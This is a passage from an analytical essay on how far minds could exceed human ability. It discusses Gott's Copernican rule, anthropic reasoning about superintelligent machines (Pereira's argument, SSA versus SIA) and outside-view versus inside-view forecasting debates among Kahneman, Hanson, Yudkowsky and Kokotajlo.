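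A rough calculation relates the bar to the gaps. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that having 30 times as many researchers would make AI research about 3 times as fast. If that relationship held at every size, output would grow as the number of people to the power of 0.32, and 30,000 experts would achieve about 28 times as much as one. By coincidence, a machine two gaps above the top researcher in the earlier example also produces 28 times as much as the median researcher if gaps add. If they multiply, it produces 1,000 times as much and far exceeds the bar. However, the guess concerns laboratories short of computing power, and 30,000 people can also cover far more specialities than one person could learn.

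A system compared with organisations can succeed either by thinking better than any person or by consisting of a great many copies that are each about as good as a human expert and cooperate better than people do. The second way doesn't require extra IQ points or further gaps above the best researcher. Genewein and colleagues consider even a single system with expert ability in a broad range of fields arguably a form of superintelligence, though it falls below their own bar. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) sets its bare minimum at a large number of AI systems that are each better than the top human expert, run at 100 times human speed and coordinate extremely well.

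Differences between people are a poor guide to the second way. We would learn more from how organisations perform as they grow, how much they lose to meetings and misunderstandings, and whether copies with the same blind spots can correct one another. Chollet's point about civilisation then becomes part of the standard, because a machine has to outperform people who already have libraries, instruments and colleagues.

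Genewein and colleagues also consider a stricter definition, which counts a system as superintelligent when adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference. Chess programs already meet this definition. They prefer the first definition, partly because people might still contribute something to AI systems that were already far above the human range. They also point out that a system that needed no intellectual help could still need people to decide which results are worth having.

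Nobody will ever run this comparison, which would require 30,000 experts to work for ten years without any tool made after 2010. Problems that a whole field has failed to solve are a partial substitute. One is the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum speed-ups, which had been open since 2009 and now has a computer-checked proof made with AI. Such cases are easiest to find in mathematics, where a proof settles the question. A system that beat every human organisation at running a hospital or negotiating a treaty would be much harder to recognise, because we would rarely know what those organisations could have achieved in its place.

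## Whether humans should expect to be typical minds

Forecasts that use differences in ability between people as a unit of measurement assume that minds more capable than the best humans are possible and that machines will reach that level. The principle of mediocrity, which presumes that we are typical, supports only the first assumption. Humans are unlikely to be at the very top of what is possible, so more capable minds probably could exist. But if such minds ever vastly outnumbered us, humans would be a tiny and unusual minority of all minds, and the principle counts against that. Someone could accept both conclusions and believe that superintelligence is possible but will never be common.

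### How much room Gott's rule leaves above us

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott turned the presumption into a formula. *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (Gott 1993) assumes only that "you are a random intelligent observer" and derives, with 95 percent confidence, a total lifespan for our species of between 0.2 million and 8 million years. The method applies to anything with a beginning and an end. If we come across it at a random moment, there is a 95 percent chance that the moment falls in the middle 95 percent of its life, in which case its future will be between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past.

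The same reasoning gives an estimate for ability. Suppose that our level is x, that the highest possible level is M, and that x is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and M. The maximum is more than k times our level exactly when x/M is less than 1/k, and the chance of that is 1/k:

P(M > kx) = 1/k

There is then an even chance that the best possible mind is more than twice as capable as ours, and a one-in-ten chance that it is more than ten times as capable.

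The formula has predicted durations fairly well. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, applied it to the 313 world leaders in power on 27 May 1993. In 295 of the 312 cases Gott could settle, or 94.55 percent, the leader's remaining time in office fell within the predicted range. That range is wide, with an upper limit about 1,500 times the lower one.

Ability is different, because the answer depends on the scale. The proposal about IQ and compute equates 50 IQ points with a tenfold increase in an underlying quantity, effective compute. We can apply the rule either to the points or to the quantity, starting from an average person with an IQ of 100:

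| Chance that the maximum is higher | Maximum IQ, if the rule applies to points | Maximum IQ, if it applies to the quantity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 115 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 150 |
| 5% | 2,000 | 165 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 200 |

Doubling the quantity adds only 50 × log₁₀ 2, or about 15 points, so the even-odds maximum falls from 200 to 115, which many people exceed. Even on the points scale, the answer depends on the mean and SD that test makers chose by convention. With a mean of 500 and an SD of 100, doubling the average score would mean scoring 5 SDs above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 175 on the current scale.

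A visitor is about as likely to arrive in one minute as in another, but no comparable process placed humans at a random point between no ability and the greatest possible ability. We therefore have no reason to expect our position to be uniformly distributed on any particular scale of ability.

Brian Weatherson (2007), in *Against the Copernicans*, shows that the rule can contradict itself even about time. Suppose one play has been running for 52 weeks and another for 4. The rule gives the newer play a probability of 4/(4 + z) of still running z weeks from now. But both plays have been running together for 4 weeks, so the rule gives the same probability that both will still be running then. This implies that if the newer play is still running, the older one is certain to be running too, which is absurd. One commenter replied that the rule may apply to each play separately but not to the pair.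 That removes the contradiction, but we still have to decide which description to use, just as we had to choose between IQ points and compute.

Another difficulty is that we already know where we are. Among all the things now in progress, half are in the first half of their lives. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, points out that once we learn how old one of them is, we should compare it only with others that reached the same age. The chance that it lasts k times its present age in total is then

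(share that last at least k times that age) / (share that last at least that age)

This equals 1/k only if the share of things that last at least a time t falls in proportion to 1/t. Dog lifespans don't follow this pattern, yet Gott's rule would give a 14-year-old dog an even chance of living to 28. Gott accepted that the rule should not be applied only to the oldest dogs in a group, and expected it to do well across the 24 dogs owned by members of Caves's department. Caves concluded that the rule suits only things with no identifiable time scale.

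Gott defends a vague starting assumption as reasonable when nothing better is available. The statistician Harold Jeffreys imagined a traveller who arrives in an unknown town and boards tram number 100. If the town has n trams, the chance of boarding any particular one is 1/n. If the traveller also starts with a probability proportional to 1/n that the town has n trams, then after boarding number 100, the probability that there are at least N trams is 100/N. This matches Gott's rule and gives an even chance of at least 200 trams.

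Better information should replace the vague assumption, and Gott agrees. When Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, Gott's rule predicted that he would serve between 3 and 4,953 more days. The constitution and the records of earlier presidents narrowed this range to between 226 and 2,796, and Clinton left after 2,795 more. For minds, evidence from physics and from machines that already outperform the best humans at some tasks deserves more weight than the rule.

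The rule does suggest that the average human is unlikely to be right at the top, whether we apply it to points or to the quantity. The chance that the highest possible IQ is below 101 is about 1 percent on the first scale and 4.5 percent on the second, though a sufficiently strange scale could make that chance large. The two scales give completely different estimates of how far away the top is.

### A species just clever enough

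Monton and Kierland (2006) defend a weaker version of Gott's idea in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*. Suppose a visitor who knows nothing about geysers finds one that has been erupting for ten minutes and another that has been erupting for ten years. It seems reasonable to expect the second to go on for longer. But if a tour bus takes visitors to a geyser to watch it start, they can't infer from the short time it has been erupting how long it will last. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers could have seen only certain cases.

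Our position on the scale of ability involves a similar bias. Only a species with language, leisure and some science can ask how intelligent it is, which excludes every species below the level required for civilisation. In *Superintelligence*, as quoted on organism.earth, Bostrom calls humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He argues that we filled this niche because we got there first, not because we are especially well suited to it.

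Technically Exists' blog post *How intelligent are we?* notes that brains took about 5 million years to evolve from a chimpanzee's to a human's, but people began farming only about 12,000 years ago. If ability had risen at a steady pace over that period, only 0.24 percent of the rise would have happened since farming began. Civilisation develops so much faster than brains that a species just clever enough to start one will have cities and universities before evolution can make it noticeably cleverer.

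A different argument reaches the same conclusion without assuming anything about speed. *Copernican Reasoning About Intelligent Extraterrestrials* (2019) examines the work of the astrophysicist Fergus Simpson, who notes that if a cut-off rules out observers across most of a bell curve, the remaining observers will tend to be close to the cut-off. Suppose the ability that species reach follows a bell curve, and only those more than 4 SDs above the mean can build a civilisation. The average species that succeeds will be only about 0.23 SDs above the threshold. If the threshold were instead 1 SD below the mean, the average successful species would be about 1.3 SDs above it. So the argument requires civilisation to be difficult for most species, which seems true on Earth, where one species out of millions has built one.

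The evidence on human evolution only partly fits the threshold argument. Our species is at least 200,000 years old, and people lived without farming for most of that time. Farming then began independently in the Middle East, China, the Americas and New Guinea within several thousand years of each other. The ancestors of these farmers had separated tens of thousands of years earlier, so it is very unlikely that each group separately evolved just enough intelligence at almost the same time. Their common ancestors were probably intelligent enough to farm already, but lacked a stable climate, dense enough populations or enough accumulated knowledge.

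That delay means humans may be further above the threshold than the blog post suggests, but not by much. Even if the first members of our species could have built a civilisation, 200,000 years is only 4 percent of 5 million.

Neanderthals had brains about as big as ours and, by Gott's figures, lasted 300,000 years without founding a civilisation. Perhaps they were below the threshold for doing so in some way that brain size doesn't reveal. Or perhaps they were above it and unlucky, in which case brains had stopped growing well before civilisation began, because bigger ones needed too much food or made births too dangerous. Humans would then be at a biological plateau rather than still evolving greater intelligence. Those constraints would limit how clever an animal could become much more than they would limit a machine.

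We also cannot infer from the absence of a more intelligent species that we are near the limit. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out that the first species to dominate the planet with tools may prevent others from following. Humans have caused mass extinctions, including those of all other hominids, and occupied the niche themselves. A newly civilised species should therefore expect to find no equals on its planet even if intelligence evolves easily.

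It is hard to judge from our own case whether human-level intelligence evolves easily, because every civilisation will find that its ancestors evolved it, however unlikely that was. Shulman and Bostrom look for evidence that avoids this bias. Octopuses, crows and elephants all evolved complex learning and some tool use, and our last common ancestor with the octopus, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature. Evolution has therefore produced fairly sophisticated minds several times from very simple nervous systems, but human-level minds only once.

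Shulman and Bostrom also use a model of "hard steps", evolutionary changes so improbable that they would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The economist Robin Hanson compares these steps to locks that a person has one hour to pick by trial and error. Some locks would take 1, 10 or 100 hours on average, but if we hear only about people who open them all in time, each difficult lock will seem to have taken about the same share of the hour. Likewise, on planets where intelligent life evolves, the hard steps should be spread fairly evenly over billions of years. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one of them happened in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

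The growth of the human brain therefore probably didn't need a long run of lucky accidents. This is weak evidence that the brain could have grown further in the same way, since growth that comes easily can still reach a limit abruptly.

The threshold effect concerns how far humans are above the least ability that allows a civilisation. It implies plenty of room above us only if that minimum is well below the most that physics allows. According to the blog post, the two are unlikely to coincide, and chess programs and the AI research tests already show that some room exists. The threshold also applies to whole populations. If a few exceptional people make most of the discoveries, a species could start a civilisation while its average member was far below the level those discoveries require. A species being near the threshold therefore doesn't establish how close its best members are to it.

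### Two rules for counting observers

So far, this report has covered how high humans rank in cognitive ability. This section uses anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that we are observers of a particular kind, to consider how many other observers there are and what they are like.

The self-sampling assumption (SSA), which Bostrom named, is the rule that one should reason as if one were a random sample from all observers in one's reference class. The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that one's existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. Shulman and Bostrom explain the difference with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if tails, a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms and learn that its number is between 1 and 10.

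With SSA alone, you start with even odds. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads but only 1 percent are after tails, so learning your room number makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. With SIA added, you start with tails 100 times as likely as heads, because you exist and tails creates 100 times as many people. Learning your room number then brings you back to even odds.

A typical observer can belong to an atypical group. *Copernican Reasoning About Intelligent Extraterrestrials* notes that half of humanity lives in six countries. The median country has a population of 5.2 million, but a randomly chosen person has a 95 percent chance of having been born in one with more than 5.8 million. Simpson applied the same reasoning to planets. He argued that observers should expect to live on an unusually crowded planet, and smaller animals live in denser populations, so the typical intelligent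 alien species is probably larger than we are. He estimated a body weight of 314 kilograms, about that of a grizzly bear. The paper agrees that such aliens are probably larger than we are but rejects his estimate, partly because it depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much body sizes vary.

For the same reason, SSA counts only against superintelligent minds being numerous. It is compatible with thousands of kinds of them, however different from us, as long as their total population is small.

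### Pereira's argument

Gott used this kind of reasoning in 1993 to conclude that we are unlikely to colonise the Galaxy. If we did, most humans would live in the colonies, and those of us on Earth would be exceptions. Pereira applies the same reasoning to machines in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (2017).

Chalmers uses "AI++" for a machine at least as far above the best human in intelligence as that human is above a mouse. Pereira argues that if anyone creates one, many more will probably follow, and these machines would then account for most of the conscious experience that ever occurs. But a typical portion of conscious experience is probably something like ours, since ours is the only example we have. Pereira concludes that AI++ will probably never become dominant, which makes it less likely that anyone will create it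 at all.

A calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that 200 billion humans will ever live, roughly twice as many as have lived so far. On one hypothesis there are never any superintelligent minds, and on the other there are a thousand times as many of them as humans, or 2 × 10¹⁴. Before taking account of being human, we think the two equally likely. On the first hypothesis every mind is human, and on the second only one in 1,001 is. If the reference class includes all these minds, SSA gives

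P(superminds | I am human) = (½ × 1/1,001) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 1/1,001) = 1/1,002

or about 0.1 percent. Other assumptions give very different results:

| Rule | Reference class | Probability of superminds |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | Humans and superminds | 0.1% |
| SSA with SIA | Humans and superminds | 50% |
| SSA | Humans only | 50% |

SIA first multiplies the odds of superminds by 1,001, because there would be 1,001 times as many observers. Learning that one is human then divides the odds by the same number. If the reference class contains only humans, being human is certain under both hypotheses and is no evidence for either.

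The result also depends on the starting odds. Someone who begins 99 percent confident that superminds will exist ends at about 9 percent under SSA with the wide class. If evidence of rapid progress in AI were a thousand times as likely on the second hypothesis as on the first, it would bring the 0.1 percent back to about even odds.

Pereira's best support for the method comes from cases where nearly everyone accepts it. If 95 percent of people have one version of a gene for colour vision and 5 percent have another, and the difference is too slight to notice, you should be 95 percent confident that you have the common version. Physicists use similar reasoning about Boltzmann brains, which are brains with false memories that would form by chance in empty space if the universe lasted long enough. Some theories imply that such brains would vastly outnumber ordinary ones, and many physicists count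 that against the theories.

One objection is that a person could not have been anyone else, any more than a sheep could have been a cow. Pereira replies that nobody needs to believe a lottery assigned us our identities. Reasoning *as if* one had gives sensible answers in the gene case, while refusing to assign any probability does not.

Pereira also says it doesn't matter that future minds don't exist yet. The philosopher John Leslie imagined an experiment in which three people receive emeralds in one century and five thousand receive them in a later one. If you get an emerald and don't know which century you are in, you should bet on the later one, because if everyone bet on the earlier one, five thousand people would lose and only three would win.

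But in Leslie's example, everyone knows that both groups will receive their emeralds and is unsure only which group they are in. In Pereira's argument, we know which group we are in but not whether the larger group will ever exist. SSA and SIA give the same answer in the emerald case but different answers about superminds, so the emerald case can't show which is right.

### Animals and the size of minds

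Humans already seem to be far from typical on their own planet. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate of 10¹⁹ insects. If each insect is conscious and counts as one observer, insect observers outnumber human ones by more than a billion to one. A reference class wide enough to include insects would then make the wrong prediction in at least one known case, our own.

Pereira's answer is to weight minds by size. Bostrom had already suggested a version of SSA that samples moments of experience instead of whole observers, so that a brain that lasts a fraction of a second counts for less than one that lasts 80 years. Pereira's version, the "super-strong self-sampling assumption", also weights each moment by how much conscious experience it contains. A human mind might contain so much more experience than an insect's that human experience is fairly typical, just as water is more typical of the Earth's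 surface than land is, even though there are more countries than oceans.

Nobody knows how to measure the amount of experience, but neuron counts allow a rough comparison. About 8.2 billion people with about 86 billion neurons each have 7 × 10²⁰ in total. Shulman and Bostrom, who were estimating the computing power needed to imitate evolution, put the total for all animals at about 10²⁵, so people have about one in 14,000 of all animal neurons. They deliberately chose a high figure by assuming that every insect has 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, although many smaller insects may have only a few thousand. At 3,000 each, insects alone would still have about 40 times as many neurons as people do.

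Humans would therefore be typical only if a mind's weight grew faster than its number of neurons. If weight grew with the square of that number, one person would count as much as about 700 billion fruit flies, and all people together would outweigh all insects several hundred times over. But no independent evidence supports such a rule. Pereira adopts weighting because the argument works only if humans are typical, so their typicality can't also count as evidence for the argument.

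Weighting would also strengthen the case against superminds. If each supermind counted as much as a million humans, the 0.1 percent probability calculated earlier would fall to about one in a billion. Even a single enormous machine could dominate the weighted total, which is why Pereira's conclusion still holds if the first AI++ grows and never makes another.

A simpler answer to the problem of animals is to restrict the reference class to minds that can wonder how typical they are. This excludes insects without any weighting but keeps superintelligent machines. So the existence of animals undermines the version of the argument that uses the widest class, but it doesn't refute the argument as a whole.

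### Machines that may not be conscious

The calculation covers only conscious minds, since nobody could find themselves being a machine with no experiences. *The Anthropic Principle Tells Us That AGI Will Not Be Conscious*, an online post presented as a musing, uses the same reasoning to reach a different conclusion, which is that artificial minds may have no experiences if they fill the future and we are not among them.

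An example shows how much this weakens Pereira's conclusion. If we start with a 50 percent probability of no superminds, 25 percent of a thousand conscious superminds for every human, and 25 percent of the same number without consciousness, SSA all but eliminates the conscious ones and leaves the other two possibilities at their original ratio of two to one. The probability of superintelligence then falls from 50 percent to about 33 percent, instead of to 0.1 percent. If we had started out 90 percent sure that any superminds would lack consciousness, the probability of superintelligence would fall only to about 47 percent.

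Pereira discusses the best-known argument that digital computers can't be conscious, John Searle's Chinese Room. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written instructions for answering Chinese questions. The answers are perfect, but the person understands none of them, and Searle held that a computer also follows instructions without understanding. Pereira replies that single neurons don't understand anything either, so understanding may belong to the whole system. Even if Searle is right, engineers could build a conscious machine that works more like a brain.

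These replies show that conscious superintelligence is possible, but the argument also needs unconscious superintelligence to be improbable. Otherwise, most of the probability that conscious superintelligence loses goes to unconscious superintelligence. This improbability is harder to show if consciousness is measured, as Pereira suggests, by Φ, a quantity from integrated information theory that concerns how strongly the parts of a physical system affect one another as a whole. Giulio Tononi, who devised the theory, holds that conventional digital computers would have almost no consciousness whatever software they ran. By that measure, a superintelligence on ordinary chips would hardly count in the sample.

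Conscious superintelligences could also exist without being the typical kind of mind. Future computers might use most of their capacity to simulate minds like ours. Pereira thinks this unlikely, because a simulation takes computing power that its owner could have used for superior minds, and because a computer can't simulate its own universe in full detail at full speed. The second point is correct, but a simulation could leave out nearly all of the universe and still contain a great many people. How a superintelligence would use its computers depends on its goals, which the limits on computing don't determine.

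### Who belongs in the sample

The result depends mainly on which minds are in the reference class. Shulman and Bostrom note that the same is true of the coin toss. If your class contains only people who have learned that they are in the first ten rooms, SSA doesn't change the odds. We know that we are human, so we could similarly leave superminds out of our class and avoid Pereira's conclusion.

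Pereira argues that the reference class should include all conscious observers across space and time, because the question is why we are ourselves and not some other kind of conscious being. Pereira accepts narrower classes for narrower questions. For example, if eye colour affects the chance of having a certain gene, people should compare themselves with others who have the same eye colour.

People who prefer a humans-only reference class can say that they too are using what they know about themselves. But if they exclude everyone who differs from them in any known respect, they can never learn anything from who or where they are. They could not favour heads after learning their room number, and might have no reason to reject a theory on which nearly all brains are Boltzmann brains. A principle for choosing the class would have to allow some of these inferences and block others, and no proposed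 principle is widely accepted.

SIA makes the choice of reference class unnecessary. Adding minds to the class raises the probability of a hypothesis by the same factor that it lowers the probability of being human under that hypothesis, so the two effects cancel. A commenter on the post about machine consciousness supports this with a thought experiment about two universes with 10¹¹ humans each, one of which will later contain 10⁵⁰ conscious machines. If every human uses SSA to conclude that their universe will have no such machines, half of them will be wrong. This is persuasive if both universes exist, but then applying SSA to the inhabitants of both also gives each human even odds. If only one universe exists, the humans are either all right or all wrong, so counting them doesn't help decide between SIA and SSA.

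SIA has problems of its own. Shulman and Bostrom compare two hypotheses, one on which intelligence evolves on most planets with life and another on which it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. SIA favours the first by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ because it implies more observers. Even if biologists found evidence that made the second a trillion trillion times as probable, someone who followed SIA should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it was false. If they gave any chance at all to a world with infinitely many observers like us, they would also have to be certain that we live in one. Many people will find it hard to believe that such conclusions follow from the mere fact that they exist.

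The fact that we are human can therefore make superintelligence a thousand times less likely or leave its odds unchanged, depending on the answer to an unsolved problem in philosophy. While that problem remains open, Pereira's conclusion deserves some weight, but not much. Someone who gives a 20 percent chance to SSA with the wide class, and averages the results, would lower the probability of superminds in the example from 50 to about 40 percent.

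Pereira's conclusion also concerns the universe as a whole. If superintelligent machines are rare across all civilisations, human experience can still be typical even if a few civilisations build them, and ours could be one of those few. Evidence about what engineers on Earth are doing bears directly on whether it is. Pereira also expected the argument to lower the odds of human-level AI, just as learning that a road is less than 100 miles long makes it less likely to be more than 10 miles long. But results in forecasting and AI research suggest that machines have already come a good part of the way to human level.

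### Deutsch's rejection of the principle

The physicist David Deutsch rejects the principle of mediocrity, which he describes as the belief that humans have no significance in the cosmic scheme of things. He quotes Stephen Hawking's remark that we are "just a chemical scum on the surface of a typical planet". The newsletter post *Principle of Mediocrity* collects Deutsch's objections from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Ordinary atomic matter makes up only about 5 percent of the universe, and a typical location is in the cold, dark emptiness between galaxies. Our planet and the matter we are made of are therefore very unusual.

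In a talk at Oxford, Deutsch (2005) compared this belief with another that people take for granted, that the Earth is a uniquely suitable "spaceship" in a hostile universe. Many people accept both, although the first implies that we live in a typical place and the second that we live in a very special one.

Deutsch is right that we aren't typical of the universe by volume or by mass. This doesn't refute SSA, because there are no observers in the empty space between galaxies whom we could have been. It is also compatible with Garriga and Vilenkin's version of the principle, under which we narrow the reference class as soon as we learn something that sets us apart. But the example shows how little we can infer from the presumption alone. Someone who assumed that we live in a typical place would have been very wrong, and only astronomy could have corrected the mistake.

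His positive reason for thinking that people are special is that they can create explanatory knowledge and use it to transform their surroundings. Goodreads' *The Beginning of Infinity Quotes* includes his definition of people as "entities that can create explanatory knowledge", which would cover aliens and machines with the same ability. For related reasons, he expects AI to be no more fundamentally intelligent than humans, as the interviewer Patel puts it.

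Bostrom and Deutsch both hold that humans crossed a threshold that no other species on Earth has crossed. Bostrom takes this as a sign that we have only just cleared it and that other minds could be far above it, while Deutsch thinks the crossing itself is what matters. On either view, the first species to build a civilisation would be the only one on its planet to have done so and far ahead of every other animal, so we can't tell from our situation on Earth which of them is right.

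## What epistemic humility supports

Our situation on Earth doesn't settle how far above us other minds could be, and many people respond by calling for epistemic humility, which they use to defend at least three policies. One forecaster keeps every estimate close to the human range. Another spreads belief over a much wider range. A third declines to say anything about minds above ours because we may be unable to think what they think. If someone asks whether a machine could be a hundred times as productive as the best scientist, the first will say almost certainly not, the second will say quite possibly, and the third won't answer.

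### Staying near the observed cases

In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was working with a team in Israel on a school curriculum about judgment and decision-making. He asked the members to write down how many months they needed to complete a draft, and their answers ranged from 18 to 30. He then asked the team's expert on curriculum development how other teams had done from a similar point. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. The expert also thought that this team was slightly below average in resources and potential. The team set this information aside and finished about eight years later.

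The story comes from Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), and the blog post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* quotes it at length. The members took an inside view, based on the details of their own project, while the expert's figures gave an outside view, based on other teams.

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, had already explained why the inside view makes planners too optimistic. Each thing that could delay a project is unlikely, but there are many of them. If 20 independent mishaps each have a 5 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 64 percent. Their remedy has five steps. A forecaster chooses a reference class, finds out how outcomes in it are distributed, makes an intuitive estimate for the new case, judges how predictable such outcomes are, and then moves the estimate towards the average of the class:

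corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between the forecaster's past predictions and the outcomes. Suppose books of a certain type sell 4,000 copies on average, and a publisher expects a new one to sell 12,000. If ρ is 0.6, the corrected estimate is 8,800. If the publisher's past predictions were uncorrelated with sales, ρ is zero and the best guess for every book of this type is 4,000.

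This is a good argument for the first policy. Someone who vividly imagines a godlike machine, but has no record of predicting such things successfully, should presumably move their estimate a long way back towards the ordinary. But Kahneman and Tversky concede that their method is very unlikely to predict an outcome beyond everything observed so far. They defend this because a fallible forecaster who tries to spot the exceptions will wrongly label many ordinary cases exceptional. That defence is sensible for books. If the class is humans, though, a superintelligence is by definition beyond all observed cases, so the method nearly rules it out before anyone looks at the evidence. Kahneman and Tversky also allow that some problems, such as when someone will find a cure for leukaemia, are essentially unique, so the forecaster has only the details of the case to go on.

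Chess shows how much the choice of reference class matters. Suppose someone in 2006 guessed that the best program of 2022 would be rated 3,600, then corrected the guess toward the human average of 1,000, using a ρ of 0.6. The corrected estimate would be 2,560, well below the 2,902 that Rybka had already reached. Another forecaster might have used the record of chess programs, whose best rating had risen by about 43 points a year since 1957. Sixteen more years at that rate gives 3,590, and Stockfish 15 was rated roughly 3,620. Both forecasters took an outside view, but the second did far better because each year's best program was developed in much the same way as the last. It is easy, however, to pick the right class in hindsight.

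### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson made the best-known use of the outside view on the future of AI. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) modeled two million years of estimated world production as a few periods of exponential growth, and added the earlier growth of animal brains for comparison.

| What grew | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous period |
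|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | – |
| Economy of hunters | 224,000 years | About 150-fold |
| Economy of farmers | 909 years | About 250-fold |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | About 140-fold |

If another transition occurs and its speed-up resembles one of these three, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. A simpler version of the model, which adds the periods together, gives a doubling time of anywhere from about two and a half weeks to four years. Hanson later expected a doubling time of a week to a month, according to a passage quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, Part 2*.

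Hanson's forecast concerns the economy rather than the ability of any single mind, but it shows that reasoning from past cases can lead to a prediction very different from them. He considers only what has happened before and predicts a world stranger than most science fiction. Another participant in the same debates, who also claimed to take an outside view, classed the expectation of a transformation by AI with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had been right 0 percent of the time.

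### Balls from the same barrel

Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, compares these two forecasts and adds a third reference class, which contains the origin of life and the beginning of human design. Judging by that class, people who expect things to go on roughly as before will look "pathetically overconservative". Whichever forecast comes true, its supporters will be able to say afterwards that they chose the right class.

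Yudkowsky then asks why the outside view works in the cases where experiments have shown that it does. Students who expected to finish an essay ten days before the deadline typically finished one day before it. Using records of many students and essays to predict when the next essay will be finished is like predicting the next ball drawn from a barrel after seeing many others drawn. He thinks the method is reliable when the new case differs from the old ones no more than they differ from one another, and when similar causes are at work in all of them.

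The second condition matters more. Growing brains, farming and industry differ so much from one another that AI might easily satisfy the first. Almost anything can belong to a class whose members have little in common, but we can infer little about the next member from such a class.

In an earlier email exchange with Hanson (*Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*), Yudkowsky (2005) held that there is no outside view of when AI will arrive. Hanson answered that even unprecedented events have a reference class. One could collect all the cases in which someone predicted such an event, and count how often it happened and how long it took. Yudkowsky objected that anyone who proposes this class already has a good idea of what the count will show, and said one might as well use predictions by people whose names end in N. There is also no existing list of such predictions, so someone with a point to prove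 would choose which ones to include. Two people who disagree could partly guard against this serious danger by agreeing on the search rules before either of them looks.

In the dialogue *The Outside View's Domain*, Yudkowsky gives Plato the argument that life must follow death because waking follows sleep. Plato's opponent replies that a life might equally resemble a candle, which burns down and doesn't relight itself. The opponent also points out that the first spacecraft to land on the Moon had no successful predecessors. Engineers calculated how the parts would behave together, and so picked a design that would work out of a vast number that wouldn't.

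Nobody understands the parts of a superintelligence well, and Yudkowsky accepts that reasoning about poorly understood causes, which he calls the weak inside view, supports only weak, qualitative conclusions. In *The Weak Inside View* (2008), he uses it to predict a speed-up in technology, while his opponent simply extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. He admits that he doesn't know how to take the disagreement further. Causal reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee agreement, but it does give two people who disagree something to investigate, such as whether faster thinking would speed up chip design. They have nothing like that to investigate if each finds a different resemblance obvious.

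Hanson replied in the comments on the 2010 essay that the inside and outside views are ends of a continuum. He wrote that what matters is how well grounded a forecaster's concepts are, and he reasonably asked about the track record of concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving". Researchers have since built a record for some measures of machine capability, including METR's time horizons, although the conclusions one can draw from it depend strongly on the choice of scale.

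### A term with too many meanings

Daniel Kokotajlo once recommended using the outside view much more, but in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) he asks people to stop using the term. He had heard them apply it to extrapolating trends, averaging several methods, correcting for bias, deferring to experts and distrusting ideas that sound weird. He estimates that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. The experiments support counting similar cases, and he thinks the other methods get undeserved credibility from sharing the name. He considers all of the methods useful in some situations, but recommends naming the specific one being used.

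Someone told Kokotajlo that because nobody has seen a takeoff (a rapid rise of AI to far beyond human ability), any attempt to understand one must rely on the outside view. He calls this exactly backwards, since the outside view would work well if we had seen many takeoffs.

One reviewer of the essay found it too absolute, arguing that people also misuse the word "truth" and nobody concludes we should give it up. Another thought the methods on Kokotajlo's list do have something in common, because they look for patterns while inside views look for mechanisms. Kokotajlo agreed that the milder advice, to ask people what they mean, was sensible, but he stood by the stronger version.

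Even the mild advice exposes a weakness in the first policy. Someone who keeps estimates near the human range "on the outside view" may have no set of cases in mind. To support the policy with a reference class, they would need a record of cases where people wondered how far something could exceed the best known examples, and it exceeded them only slightly. Chess programs, maize and giraffes would count against the policy, while many inventions that disappointed their makers would count in its favour. Nobody seems to have assembled such a record, so the policy mostly amounts to distrust of weird conclusions. That distrust has some value, since most weird claims are false, but it doesn't justify treating any ability beyond the best human's as weird.

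### When doubt about the curve outweighs the curve

The second policy starts from the possibility that one's model is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied scientific reports that give a catastrophe a tiny probability. Such a report, they point out, gives only the probability that the event happens if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the event and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

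P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Their example is a report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument contains a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it does. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

We can treat the bell curve in the same way. Suppose someone considers a new kind of mind and asks how likely it is to be more than six SDs above the human mean. If the mind were a random draw from the human population, the probability would be about 10⁻⁹. Now allow a 1 percent chance that the curve doesn't apply to it, and give such a mind a 10 percent probability in that case:

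P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

The total is about a million times what the curve gives, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Under the same assumptions, the curve hardly matters beyond about three SDs above the mean, because the probability it gives has already fallen to one in a thousand by that point.

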